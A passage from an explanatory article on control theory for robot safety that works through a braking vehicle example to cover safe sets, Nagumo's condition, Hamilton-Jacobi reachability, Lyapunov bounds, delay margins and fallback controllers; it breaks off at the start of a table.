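# Feedback Control and State Estimation in the Safety of Robots and Other Embodied AI Systems

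## What feedback control and state estimation do in a robot

Feedback control uses measurements to correct a machine's motion while it moves. State estimation uses sensor readings, which are never exact, to work out where the machine is, how fast it is going and which way it points. Engineers used both long before vehicles had neural networks. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes an early case of feedback control, the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. Its weighted balls swing outward as the engine speeds up and close the throttle, which slows the engine. Robots, drones and automated cars work on the same principle, with a computer in place of the mechanical linkage. The principle matters for safety because an engineer who has an equation for how the machine moves can sometimes prove that it will not do harm, and can list the proof's assumptions.

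For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) towards a person standing 8 m ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Under full braking it needs 6²/(2 × 5) = 3.6 m and 1.2 seconds to stop. If it brakes at once, it stops with 4.4 m to spare. If it continues at 6 m/s for more than about 0.73 seconds before braking, it cannot stop before reaching the person. These figures assume exact sensors, brakes that act instantly, a level dry road and a person who stands still. No real vehicle meets all of these conditions, and each departure from them can reduce the 4.4 m margin.

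### Once round the loop

The loop starts at the sensors. A camera records an image, a laser range finder measures distances, wheel sensors count rotations, and an inertial unit measures acceleration and turning. The estimator, an algorithm, combines these readings with a model of how the vehicle moves to estimate the vehicle's position and speed relative to the person. The controller is the rule that turns this estimate into a command, such as braking at 3 m/s². The actuators, here the brakes, turn the command into a force. The vehicle slows by an amount that also depends on the slope, the wind and the road surface. Its new position and speed change the sensor readings, and the cycle begins again.

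On a real vehicle, the parts of this loop run at different speeds. Åström and Murray describe "Alice", a Ford van that a Caltech team converted for the DARPA Grand Challenge, the US government's races for driverless vehicles, in 2005 and 2007. Its cameras scanned 10 to 30 times a second and its laser units 10 times a second, while its inertial navigation package could supply position and orientation 200 times a second. A vehicle moving at 6 m/s travels 3 cm between inertial updates and 60 cm between laser scans, so the estimator has to predict the vehicle's state between scans.

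The sensors affect the brakes and the brakes affect what the sensors measure, so an engineer has to analyse the whole loop at once. Components that behave well separately can oscillate or go out of control when connected, just as a microphone held too near its own loudspeaker starts to howl.

### The model, and what feedback adds to it

The analysis begins with the state: the quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the machine will move. For a vehicle on a straight road two numbers are enough, its position p and its speed v. Put p = 0 where the vehicle is now, so that the person stands at p = 8. The input u is the braking, between 0 and 5 m/s². Everything else that changes the motion goes into the disturbance d. The model is then

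x' = f(x, u, d)

where x stands for the state (p, v) and x' for its rate of change. In words: how the state changes depends on the present state, the command and the disturbance. For the vehicle, as long as it is moving, the equation has two lines:

p' = v
v' = −u + d

Position changes at a rate equal to the speed, and speed falls at a rate equal to the braking minus the disturbance d. A downhill slope or worn brake pads make d positive.

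In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping autonomous systems safe, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) include wind, motor wear and modelling error in d. They add a second equation, y = h(x, u, d), for the sensor readings y, where d includes sensor disturbances such as noise or an obstacle that blocks the view. Computers act at intervals, so Hsu, Hu and Fisac mostly write the model in steps, with the next state as a function of the present one. They warn that safety then has to hold between the steps as well.

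A designer can use the model to choose a braking command in advance, and the vehicle can then apply it without sensors. Engineers call this open-loop control. Suppose the vehicle should stop 2 m short of the person, at p = 6. Constant braking at 3 m/s² does that exactly, since 6²/(2 × 3) = 6. But if the road runs downhill steeply enough to take 1 m/s² off the braking (a gradient of about one in ten), the vehicle slows at only 2 m/s², would need 9 m to stop, and hits the person at 2 m/s.

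A feedback controller recalculates the braking at every instant. It commands v²/(2(6 − p)), the braking that would stop the vehicle at p = 6 from its present position and speed. On level ground this is again a steady 3 m/s². On the slope the vehicle slows less than commanded, so the commanded braking rises, reaching the limit of 5 m/s² with about 0.8 m left to the mark. The vehicle then brakes fully and stops at about p = 6.2, 20 cm past the mark and some 1.8 m from the person, even though nothing on board measured the slope.

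Feedback is attractive mainly because it works without precise knowledge of the machine. In Åström and Murray's example of cruise control, a car accelerates from 25 to 30 m/s in about 5 seconds whether its mass is 1,000 or 3,000 kg. The most common controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, need no model of the machine. Li (2026), in *Handling Control System Uncertainty*, points out that these controllers work only when the task is "friendly" and tend to fail on complicated ones.

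Feedback control passes sensor noise on to the brakes, and it corrects an error only after the error has appeared. It also cannot produce more braking than the actuators can deliver. If the slope in the example had been steeper, the commanded braking would have reached the 5 m/s² limit earlier, and beyond that point the controller could only have kept the brakes fully on.

### A stable system can be unsafe

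Much of control theory concerns stability, meaning that the state returns to a target after being pushed away. Safety here means that the state never enters the harmful set, which contains all the states that count as harm. For the vehicle, these are the states where p = 8 and the speed is above zero.

Control theory took the distinction between safety (bad things do not happen) and liveness (good things eventually happen) from computer science. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. Stability is a kind of liveness, since the state eventually reaches its target. According to the paper, control theorists had given liveness far more attention than safety.

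The vehicle example shows that a stable controller can still be unsafe. Suppose the controller brakes in proportion to speed, with u = 0.6v. The braking never exceeds 3.6 m/s², which is within the brakes' limit, and on a level road the speed falls smoothly towards zero from any starting value, so the system is stable. But the vehicle loses only 0.6 m/s for every metre it travels, so it needs 10 m to stop from 6 m/s and hits the person, 8 m away, at 1.2 m/s. The stability proof is correct, but it shows only that the speed tends to zero, not how far the vehicle travels first. With u = 0.8v, the same proof applies and the vehicle stops in 7.5 m, just short of the person.

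A system can also be safe without being stable. For example, a vehicle that shuttled forever between p = 0 and p = 5 would never settle, but it would not hurt anyone.

Li describes a simulated cart that has to balance two linked pendulums and roll to a chosen spot. The controller is based on a linear approximation of the physics that is accurate only while the pendulums are nearly upright. It works when the cart starts near its goal. When the cart starts far away, the controller commands such a large acceleration that the pendulums swing out to angles where the approximation no longer holds, and control fails. Li keeps the same controller but moves the target gradually from the starting point to the goal, so the cart never has far to go. With that change the cart reaches the goal from 20 units away, and Li reports, based on simulation, that it can do so from any distance. The original design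 aimed at the final state and ignored the states in between, on which safety depends.

Stability and safety require different kinds of proof. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) explains that a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every path, shows that the system converges to its goal, while a barrier function shows that it never enters an unsafe region. Hsu and colleagues note that a stability proof often yields a region that the state cannot leave, and if that region contains no harmful state, the proof also establishes safety. Designers work with a safe set smaller than the set of all states outside the harmful set, because some of those states lead unavoidably to harm. For example, when the vehicle is 3 m from the person and still moving at 6 m/s, it has not hit anyone but can no longer avoid doing so.

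### From Kalman's paper to Apollo

So far we have assumed that p and v are known. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the standard way to estimate them, now called the Kalman filter. The filter updates its estimate with each new measurement, without storing the old ones, and keeps a running figure for how accurate the estimate is.

Kalman's work was first used on a safety problem. Stanley Schmidt headed a branch at NASA's Ames Research Center that was studying how to navigate to the Moon, a trip on which a small error at departure grows into a large one by arrival. According to SpaceRef, other electrical engineers had rejected Kalman's work. *Honoring a legacy algorithm* (Song, 2016) reports that Schmidt found the paper hard to follow. In NASA's account, Schmidt's son says his father invited Kalman to lecture at Ames and saw there how to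 solve the problem. The one obstacle was that Kalman's theory was linear, and a spacecraft's motion between the Earth and the Moon is nonlinear.

Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, represent a spacecraft's state with six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, each measured as a deviation from a reference trajectory. For small deviations the equations of motion are close to linear, so Kalman's method applies. At each sighting (the angle to the Earth, for instance), the computer predicts the instrument's reading, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, and corrects the estimate by a weighted share of the difference. They tested the scheme in simulation. McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool*, call this work at Ames the first publicly known application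 of the Kalman filter, and the origin of what engineers now call the extended Kalman filter. A version of it flew on Apollo 11. Grewal and Andrews (2010), in *Applications of Kalman Filtering in Aerospace 1960 to the Present*, write that the method first had to be proven effective and reliable because astronauts' lives were at stake.

The 1962 report explicitly assumes that the spacecraft falls freely, with negligible disturbing forces. It also assumes that the instrument errors average out to zero, because calibration has removed any constant bias, and that their spread is known. Rocket burns are brief and rare, so the loop is open for most of the flight and the engineers can treat estimation as a separate problem. These assumptions are nearly true in space. But when a vehicle is a second or so away from a person, the road disturbs its motion, it brakes continuously, and it has no period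 without control action in which to refine its estimate.

### Where learned components enter

The Ames group could write down the equations of motion. In many robots today, a trained neural network replaces one of the equations, whether in perception, in the motion model or in the policy, which chooses the commands. One good reason for this is that nobody can write an equation that takes a camera image and returns the distance to a pedestrian. Hsu and colleagues note that traditional model-based methods struggle to generalise and scale up, while data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees.

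In perception, the network replaces the sensor equation y = h(x, u, d). A proof needs a limit on the sensor's error, but the network's developer usually has only an average error over test images, which doesn't limit the error in a particular scene. The errors also may not cancel out over time, as Smith and colleagues assumed they would, because a scene that causes an error in one frame will probably do so in the next. Suppose the vehicle waits until the last moment and brakes fully when the reported gap is 3.6 m. If the network places the person 1 m too far away, the true gap is 2.6 m, and the vehicle hits the person at about 3.2 m/s.

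A learned motion model replaces f. If its training data came from dry roads, it will predict 5 m/s² of braking on a wet road that gives 3, and the robot will take 6 m to stop instead of the predicted 3.6 m. A handwritten equation can be wrong in the same way, but an engineer can find its term for tyre grip and put a range on it, while a network may have no part that corresponds to grip.

In the third case, a learned policy replaces the rule for u. One line of arithmetic was enough to show that u = 0.8v is safe, because the rule has the same simple form at every speed. A network with millions of parameters cannot be checked this way. Even if an engineer runs it from ten thousand starting states and the robot stops every time, this does not prove that the robot will stop from the states in between.

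Duplicating the network gives only weak protection against its failures. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which proposes an architecture for monitoring such systems while they run, notes that this kind of redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components. Two networks trained on the same data are likely to miss the same pedestrian. It is more promising to pair the network with something of a different kind, such as another type of sensor or a simple controller that an engineer can analyse.

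### Two meanings of "guarantee"

Engineers use the word "guarantee" in two senses. A worst-case guarantee, often called "robust" in the literature, means that the state will stay out of the harmful set for all time under any sequence of disturbances drawn from a specified set. To stop within 8 m, the vehicle needs a net deceleration of 36/16 = 2.25 m/s². Full braking from the start therefore protects the person as long as slope, road surface and worn pads together reduce the deceleration by less than 2.75 m/s². This is a theorem about the two-line model, and it does not cover a sheet of ice that reduces the deceleration by 4 m/s².

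A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances and limits the chance of ever entering the harmful set to at most a small number δ, so harm can occur even when every assumption is true. If the loss of braking reaches 2.75 m/s² in no more than one stop in 10,000, full braking from the start keeps the person safe with a probability of at least 99.99 per cent.

Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees suit a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump is tolerable, but distrust them for cars, because the worst events are also rare and a statistical assessment can miss them. Their argument is reasonable, but worst-case guarantees also depend partly on statistics. Somebody had to choose the figure of 2.75, very likely from a finite number of measured stops. A designer can't avoid this problem by enlarging the set of disturbances until it covers everything. Hsu and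 colleagues mention the extreme case of a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. That model is consistent with anything that could ever happen, so nobody can use it to prove safety. Both kinds of guarantee hold only within stated conditions, which for a whole system make up its operational design domain.

The period that a probability covers also matters. Some methods limit the chance of harm at each step of the computer, others over a fixed stretch of time or over the whole life of the machine. At ten steps a second, a limit of one in a million per step guarantees only that the chance of harm in an hour is no more than 3.6 per cent, because an hour contains 36,000 steps.

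## Turning a hazard into a set of safe states

The arithmetic so far took the harmful set as given. In practice, someone has to define it and then determine which of the states outside it are safe. The natural order is to list the hazards, fix the operational design domain, write each hazard as a harmful set, put limits on the disturbances and the actuators, and finally remove every state from which the machine can no longer avoid harm. The remaining states form the largest safe set.

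### From a list of hazards to a harmful set

Industrial standards define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) compares these standards with control theory and points out that a hazard does not require a fault. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers functions that work as built but not well enough, such as a camera that cannot make out a person against a low sun. How likely and how severe each harm may be belongs in the safety case. Here the list of harms only has to be complete, and for the vehicle in the example the only entry is striking the person ahead.

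The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which the system should work safely. It can include limits on place, weather, time of day and traffic. Hsu and colleagues use it to answer critics who think safety proofs aim at absolute safety. Suppose the vehicle works in a paved yard, in daylight, at up to 6 m/s, on gradients of up to 5 per cent and never on ice. Suppose also, for now, that people near it stand still, although nobody could enforce this in a real yard. According to Hess and colleagues, the standards also require the vehicle to detect when it is about to leave this domain and to start a controlled fallback, which in the simplest case is a stop.

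Next, the designer expresses the hazard in the model's variables. For the vehicle, this gives the harmful set already used, p = 8 at any speed above zero. Where to set the boundary of the harmful set is partly a choice, and it can lie well before a collision. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) counts a state as unsafe when two aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration mandates. The yard's owner could likewise count any approach within a metre of a person as unsafe.

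If there are several hazards, the designer has to combine their harmful sets before working out which states are safe. For example, a vehicle with a person ahead and a wall on its left may be able to avoid the person by swerving left, or the wall by going straight, but not both. Analyzing each hazard separately would wrongly classify this state as safe.

The actuators and disturbances need limits too, because with unlimited braking every state short of contact would be safe, and with unlimited disturbances no state in which the vehicle is moving would be. The vehicle's maximum braking is 5 m/s². A 5 per cent downhill gradient reduces this by about 0.5 m/s², and the designer might allow another 0.5 m/s² for worn pads, so the disturbance d is at most 1 m/s².

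### Removing the states that are already lost

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels

v²/(2a)

before it stops. This formula gave the 3.6 m for 6 m/s and 5 m/s². The distance grows with the square of the speed: it is 0.9 m from 3 m/s and 14.4 m from 12 m/s. Leaving the disturbance aside for a moment, the largest safe set therefore contains every state in which the remaining gap, 8 − p, is at least v²/10. Hess and colleagues derive the same set for the same numbers, with the vehicle starting 8 m away at 6 m/s.

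The vehicle 3 m from the person at 6 m/s is outside this set because even under full braking it reaches the person after about 0.7 seconds, at 2.4 m/s. Hess and colleagues call such states "potential collision states". Harm has not yet occurred in them, but the controller can no longer prevent it, so the designer has to remove them along with the harmful states.

The disturbance increases the number of lost states. If slope and wear can take 1 m/s² off the braking, the vehicle can count on only 4 m/s² and needs 36/8 = 4.5 m to stop from 6 m/s. At that speed and 4 m away, it can stop on a level road with new pads but not on the worst slope with the worst pads, so a worst-case guarantee has to exclude that state. These sets also assume that the vehicle knows p and v exactly. Margins for uncertain measurements come later.

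A formula for the stopping distance is enough to identify which states to remove here because the vehicle has one direction and one sensible emergency action. Most robots have no such formula, but a computer can still remove the states in rounds. It first removes every state from which, whatever the command, some allowed disturbance leads into the harmful set within one short step. It then adds the removed states to the harmful set and repeats the test until there are no more states to remove.

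### Nagumo's condition

A set of states is invariant if the state, once inside, never leaves. A safe set must exclude the harmful states and be invariant under some controller despite the assumed disturbances. Nagumo's theorem of 1942 lets us check invariance by looking only at the set's boundary, instead of simulating every path, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many.

Describe the set by a function h that is positive inside it, zero on the boundary and negative outside. With the controller fixed and no disturbance, the state moves with velocity f(x). The set is invariant exactly when

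∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary.

At the boundary, the gradient ∇h points straight into the set. Its dot product with the velocity is positive when the velocity also points inward, zero when it runs along the boundary, and negative when it points outward. A continuous path can't leave the set without crossing the boundary, so if the velocity never points outward there, the state stays inside. With disturbances, the inequality must hold for the worst one allowed.

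For the vehicle without disturbances, h = 8 − p − v²/10. The rate of change of h along the motion is −v + (v/5)(u − d). Under full braking with d = 0, this rate is zero, so a vehicle on the boundary stays on it and comes to rest just as it reaches the person. With any weaker braking, the rate is negative and the vehicle leaves the set. The rate is also negative, at −0.2v, under full braking with d = 1, so the set is too large for that disturbance. Replacing v²/10 with v²/8, as in the 4.5 m calculation, makes the rate zero in this worst case.

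Some rules that sound safe also fail the condition. "Stay at least 3 m from the person" corresponds to h = 5 − p, whose rate of change is −v. This rate is negative at every speed above zero and contains no braking term, so no controller can make the set invariant. A usable rule has to involve speed as well as distance.

The theorem, as Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues state it in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. If we write the same 3 m rule as h = (5 − p)³, the gradient is zero at p = 5, so the product is zero too and the inequality appears to hold even when the vehicle drives straight through the boundary. Wabersich and colleagues also note that the theorem has no general counterpart for models that move in steps. In one step, a state can jump from well inside the set to well outside it without ever being on the boundary.

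### A game between the controller and the disturbance

Nagumo's condition tests a proposed set, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation it solves, constructs the largest safe set. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller acts to keep the state out of the harmful set and the disturbance acts to drive it in. Bansal and colleagues give the disturbance an advantage by letting it respond at each instant to the command the controller has just chosen. Wind and slopes do not respond to commands, but the worst disturbance for a given command could still occur by chance, and a guarantee has to cover it. As *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains, the disturbance may depend on the commands up to the present but not on future ones.

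Asking only who wins gives a yes or a no for each state. The method instead computes a number, the value function V(x). For the vehicle, V is the smallest gap to the person that will ever occur if the controller does its best and the disturbance its worst. With disturbances of up to 1 m/s²,

V = 8 − p − v²/8

At the start of the example, V is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 m, the distance to spare after a worst-case stop. For the vehicle 3 m away at 6 m/s, V is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 m, so in the model it stops 1.5 m past the person's position. The states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set, and V is the margin of each state.

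In general nobody can write V down directly, so a computer finds it by solving an equation. If ℓ(x) is the present gap, here 8 − p, the equation is

0 = min { ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of min over d of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) }

The first term keeps V from exceeding the present gap, since the smallest gap from now on cannot be larger than the gap now. The second is Nagumo's expression with V in place of h, evaluated for the best command against the worst disturbance. At least one of the two terms must be zero. For a moving vehicle, the second is zero because full braking with the worst slope and brake pads holds V constant until the vehicle stops. The command that achieves the maximum is the best emergency action, so the calculation yields a controller as well as the set.

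The computation usually covers a finite horizon and finds the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the disturbance can force harm at some moment within that horizon. The horizon has to be long enough. If it were half a second, the vehicle 3 m away at 6 m/s would count as safe because under worst-case braking it covers only 2.5 m in that time, even though it hits the person a little later.

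### What the grid costs

The standard solvers store V at the points of a grid over the state space and update every point repeatedly. With 51 points along each axis, the grid has 2,601 points for the vehicle's two variables, about 133,000 for three variables, 6.8 million for four and 17.6 billion for six. Ten variables would require about 10¹⁷ points, and storing a single four-byte number at each would take nearly half a million terabytes. Each added variable multiplies the work by 51, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. The usual rigid-body model of a drone has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation.

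Faster hardware helps with small problems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a three-variable pursuit problem with 51 points per axis in 8.9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A four-variable problem takes 220 milliseconds, too slow for a loop that runs 30 times a second. Using 31 points per axis reduces this to 16 milliseconds, but the points would be about 27 cm apart over the example's 8 m. The speed is useful because engineers have usually computed the set once, over minutes or hours, and a stored set goes out of date when the wind or the obstacles change. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth remains, and they recommend other methods above four variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the most grid methods have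 handled in practice is six variables.

One way to reduce the computation is to use fewer variables. Two aircraft flying at fixed speeds and the same altitude have three variables each, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, so three variables are enough instead of six. Another way is to split the model. Bansal and colleagues report computing reachable sets for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover by dividing its dynamics into smaller subsystems. If a model does not split cleanly, an engineer can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in the other, which errs on the safe side by excluding more states than necessary.

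The third route replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. However, a trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. *ConDR* (2026) points out that such methods recover the exact value function only as the remaining error vanishes over the whole state space, and no finished training run achieves this. Where the network puts V too high, it can classify an unsafe state as safe. *ConDR* therefore trains the network so that its errors tend to enlarge the unsafe set, which also produces more false alarms. That is a sensible direction to err in, but the training objective does not guarantee that every error will go that way. Grids also have errors, though much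 smaller ones on small problems, and Wabersich and colleagues allow for them by requiring V to be at least 0.02 instead of zero.

### Smaller sets that cost less

A designer who does not need the largest safe set can often find a smaller one by hand. For the vehicle, one such set, based on the previous section's controller u = 0.8v, contains all states in which the gap is at least 1.25v, for speeds up to 6 m/s. On a level road, the rate of change of h = 8 − p − 1.25v under that controller is −v + 1.25 × 0.8v = 0, so Nagumo's condition holds. At 6 m/s this set requires a gap of 7.5 m, compared with 3.6 m for the largest set. A vehicle 5 m away at 6 m/s would therefore fall outside the smaller set, although full braking would stop it with 1.4 m to spare.

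Wabersich and colleagues make the comparison on a pendulum balancing upright, with a motor limited to 3 newton-metres. The specification permits angles of up to 0.3 radians either way and rotation of up to 0.6 radians per second. A good part of that region is unsafe, because beyond about 0.15 radians gravity is stronger than the motor and a pendulum at rest there will fall. The grid method, with 101 × 201 points, took about a minute on a laptop. Wabersich and colleagues also built two elliptical safe sets by hand, both clearly smaller than the grid's. The ellipses cover only about 17 and 19 per cent of the permitted region, calculated from the published coefficients.

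Sum-of-squares programming automates part of the manual work. The designer fixes the degree of a polynomial h, and an optimiser searches for coefficients that satisfy the invariance condition. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares is never negative, and an optimiser can search efficiently for a way to write the polynomial in that form. This could work perfectly for the vehicle, because the true boundary is quadratic. Hess and colleagues note that the method typically requires dynamics that are polynomial and depend linearly on the command, which excludes many real machines. When the true boundary has a more complicated shape than the chosen degree allows, the computed safe set is too small.

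A safe set that is too small can make a machine less safe, because an owner whose machine cannot do its job has good reason to switch the protection off. Hsu and colleagues observe that some safe set is nearly always easy to find; a robot among fixed obstacles, for example, is safe if it never moves. They recall prototype automated cars that took the exit ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic.

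### How a correct calculation can give a wrong set

All these methods take the set of harmful states as given. Hess and colleagues state that the resulting guarantee depends on whether the designer has identified those states correctly, and that the hazard list and the operational design domain have to come from elsewhere in the development process.

Suppose the yard vehicle carries a stack of boxes 1.2 m high and 0.5 m deep, and nobody listed a falling load as a hazard. If the stack does not slide, it tips forward once braking exceeds about 4.1 m/s². In the analysis, the best emergency action is to brake at 5 m/s², so the vehicle stops in time but drops its load towards the person it avoided. Adding the hazard to the list limits braking to about 4 m/s² and lengthens the stopping distance from 3.6 to 4.5 m, before allowing for slope and wear.

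The assumption that people stand still fails just as easily. If the person walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, they cover 1.8 m during the 1.2-second stop, and the vehicle needs a gap of 5.4 m. If the gap is only 4 m, which is safe according to the disturbance-free calculation, the vehicle is still moving at about 2.5 m/s when it hits them. The model can include the person's movement either as another state variable, which has the drawback just described, or as a disturbance with a maximum speed. Choosing that maximum requires a judgement about whether people in the yard ever run.

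A disturbance included in the model can also exceed its assumed limit. Suppose the designer allowed for a 1 m/s² loss of braking deceleration and the vehicle waits until the 4.5 m boundary to brake, but spilled oil causes a loss of 2 m/s². The vehicle hits the person at 3 m/s, even though every step of the proof was correct. One response is to check the limit during operation. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor whose safety analysis was updated from flight data, and whose safety controller also took over when confidence in the analysis fell. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance, the quadrotor retreated from it, although the analysis modelled the quadrotor as a single moving point.

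For some harms, the procedure fails at an earlier stage because nobody can write the harmful set in the model's variables. For example, whether a robot arm spills a cup of coffee depends on how the liquid sloshes, the cup's shape and how full it is, but a model of the arm's joint angles and speeds includes none of these. An engineer can limit tilt and acceleration instead, but limits strict enough for a full cup make the robot needlessly slow with a half-empty one. Researchers also try to learn such constraints from images or language, as in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), but the boundary of the harmful set then becomes another learned component that can be wrong.

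## Designing the controller and the fallback

A safe set helps only if some controller keeps the machine inside it. The designer also needs a simple backup controller that has been analysed, for when the normal one can't be trusted. Full braking is enough for the yard vehicle. The choice is much harder for a two-legged balancing robot, because it falls over when its motors stop.

### Holding a position

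Suppose the vehicle should stop at a mark 2 m short of the person and stay there, using motors that can push it either way. In this section x is the vehicle's position relative to the mark, negative before it and positive beyond it. The command u is now the acceleration that the motors and brakes produce, so braking counts as negative. The model is

x' = v
v' = u + d

and a simple controller is

u = −4x − 4v

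The first term pulls the vehicle towards the mark like a spring, and the second resists its motion like a damper. With no disturbance, putting the controller into the model gives x'' + 4x' + 4x = 0. A motion of the form eˢᵗ satisfies this equation when s² + 4s + 4 = (s + 2)² = 0. Engineers call the solutions poles, and here both are at −2. Every motion of the vehicle therefore has the form (A + Bt)e⁻²ᵗ, which decays to zero. If a pole were positive, errors would grow, and if the poles were a complex pair, the vehicle would oscillate.

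At the start of the example the vehicle is 6 m before the mark and moving at 6 m/s, so x = −6(1 + t)e⁻²ᵗ. Since x is always negative, the vehicle approaches the mark without passing it. The braking starts at zero and peaks after half a second at 4.4 m/s², below the limit of 5 m/s². After three seconds the vehicle is 6 cm short of the mark.

If the yard slopes down towards the person at 5 per cent, gravity adds a constant disturbance of about 0.5 m/s². When the vehicle has settled, its speed and acceleration are both zero, so −4x + 0.5 = 0 and it rests at x = 0.125 m, which is 12.5 cm beyond the mark. The controller pushes back only in response to an error, so holding the vehicle against the slope requires a permanent error. A designer can remove this offset by adding a third term, −k times the accumulated sum of x, and the loop remains stable for any k between 0 and 16. However, the sum keeps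 growing while the brakes are at their limit, and the vehicle may then overshoot while the sum falls again.

### A bound without solving the equation

The formula for x was available only because the model is linear and the disturbance is constant. For most robots, nobody can write such a formula. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced a method in the 1890s that does not need one. The designer looks for a function of the state, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every motion.

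The obvious candidate is the energy of the imaginary spring plus the energy of motion, 2x² + v²/2. Its rate of change under the controller is −4v². That is nearly good enough, but the rate is zero whenever the vehicle is momentarily at rest, even a metre from the mark, so the proof needs an extra argument that the vehicle cannot stay there. A less obvious function avoids the gap:

W = 36x² + 8xv + 5v²

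The function equals 32.8x² + 5(v + 0.8x)², which is positive everywhere except at rest on the target. Its rate of change is 72xv + 8v² + (8x + 10v)(−4x − 4v), which simplifies to −32(x² + v²) and is negative everywhere except in that same state. For a linear model, solving a small set of linear equations gives the coefficients of such a function.

W also bounds the vehicle's distance from the mark. If the vehicle starts at rest 1 m away, W starts at 36 and can only fall. So 32.8x² cannot exceed 36, and the vehicle stays within 1.05 m of the mark. The true maximum distance is 1 m. In terms of Nagumo's condition, every ellipse of constant W encloses an invariant set.

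If d varies between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², the rate of change of W gains a term (8x + 10v)d, but W still falls whenever √(x² + v²) is above 0.2. A vehicle that starts at rest on the mark then stays within 21 cm of it, even if the disturbance changes sign at the worst possible moments. The exact worst case for this loop is the steady push already considered, which gives an offset of 12.5 cm, so the Lyapunov bound is about 70 per cent too large. That excess is modest here, but the bound may be much looser on a complicated machine, and a designer who fails to find a suitable function still does not know whether the machine is stable. The same conditions apply when u comes from a neural network, although checking them at every state then takes specialised software.

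### Late measurements

We assumed in the proof that the command u responds to the present x and v, but in practice it depends on measurements that are some time τ old. We can find the longest delay that the loop tolerates from the borderline case, in which the vehicle oscillates forever at constant amplitude, with x = cos ωt.

The controller has to supply an acceleration of size ω² to sustain this swing. The command 4x + 4v has size 4√(1 + ω²). Setting the two equal gives ω⁴ = 16(1 + ω²), so ω is about 4.12 radians a second, or one full swing every 1.5 seconds.

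The timing has to match as well. Because of the velocity term, x + v reaches its peak earlier than x does, by an angle whose tangent is ω. Here that lead is 1.33 radians, or 76 degrees, and it is what damps the motion. A delay of τ uses up ωτ radians of it. Nothing remains when

τ = 1.33/4.12 ≈ 0.32 s

and with any longer delay the swings grow. At 0.4 s each full swing is roughly twice the size of the one before, until the motors reach their limits. A camera with 10 frames a second, a neural network that takes 100 ms to process each frame and brakes that take another 100 ms to respond would together use up most of the 0.32 s.

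Stronger gains make the problem worse. The controller u = −16x − 8v puts both poles at −4, responds twice as fast and reduces the offset on the slope to 3 cm, but it tolerates a delay of only 0.16 s. A designer who tunes the controller in a simulation without delay will tend to choose the stronger gains and may discover the delay only on the real machine.

### Letting an optimiser choose

A controller for a drone with twelve state variables and four rotors has 48 gains, too many to pick by hand. In linear-quadratic control, the designer instead chooses how heavily to penalize position error, speed and control effort, and a standard calculation finds the gains that minimize the total cost for a linear model. For example, minimizing the integral of 16x² + 8v² + u² gives the controller u = −4x − 4v. If the model is right and the controller has access to the full state, the result is always stable,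 and with a single command it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, which lets it tolerate some delay. That margin can shrink to almost nothing when the controller acts on an estimate of the state.

A linear-quadratic controller ignores limits. If the vehicle were 4 m before the mark at 6 m/s, the formula would immediately command 8 m/s² of braking, which the brakes cannot deliver. Model predictive control includes the limits in its calculation. At each step, a computer plans commands for the next second or two and chooses the plan that best meets its objective while respecting every limit, such as braking of at most 5 m/s² and no contact with the person. The machine carries out the plan's first command, then measures and plans again.

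This can still fail if the plans are too short. Suppose each plan covers only half a second, and the vehicle is moving at 6 m/s with a person 3.2 m ahead. A plan to keep rolling at that speed is acceptable because it ends 0.2 m short of the person. But the vehicle already needs 3.6 m to stop, so the computer soon finds no acceptable plan.

The usual remedy is to require every plan to end inside a safe set, for example with the vehicle at rest. If there is an acceptable plan now, there will then be one at the next step too, because the vehicle can finish the current plan and stay still. This holds only if the vehicle behaves as the model predicts, so the designer has to tighten the limits to allow for disturbances. If the computer does not finish a new plan in time, the vehicle carries on with the last one as its fallback.

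### What to fall back on

A fallback should end in a state where the machine can remain without doing harm, ideally with its power off. The machine also has to reach that state safely, using only the sensors and motors that still work. Stopping meets both conditions for the yard vehicle on flat ground, but other machines need a different fallback.

| Fallback | Suits | What must still work | How it can do harm |
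|---|---|---|---|
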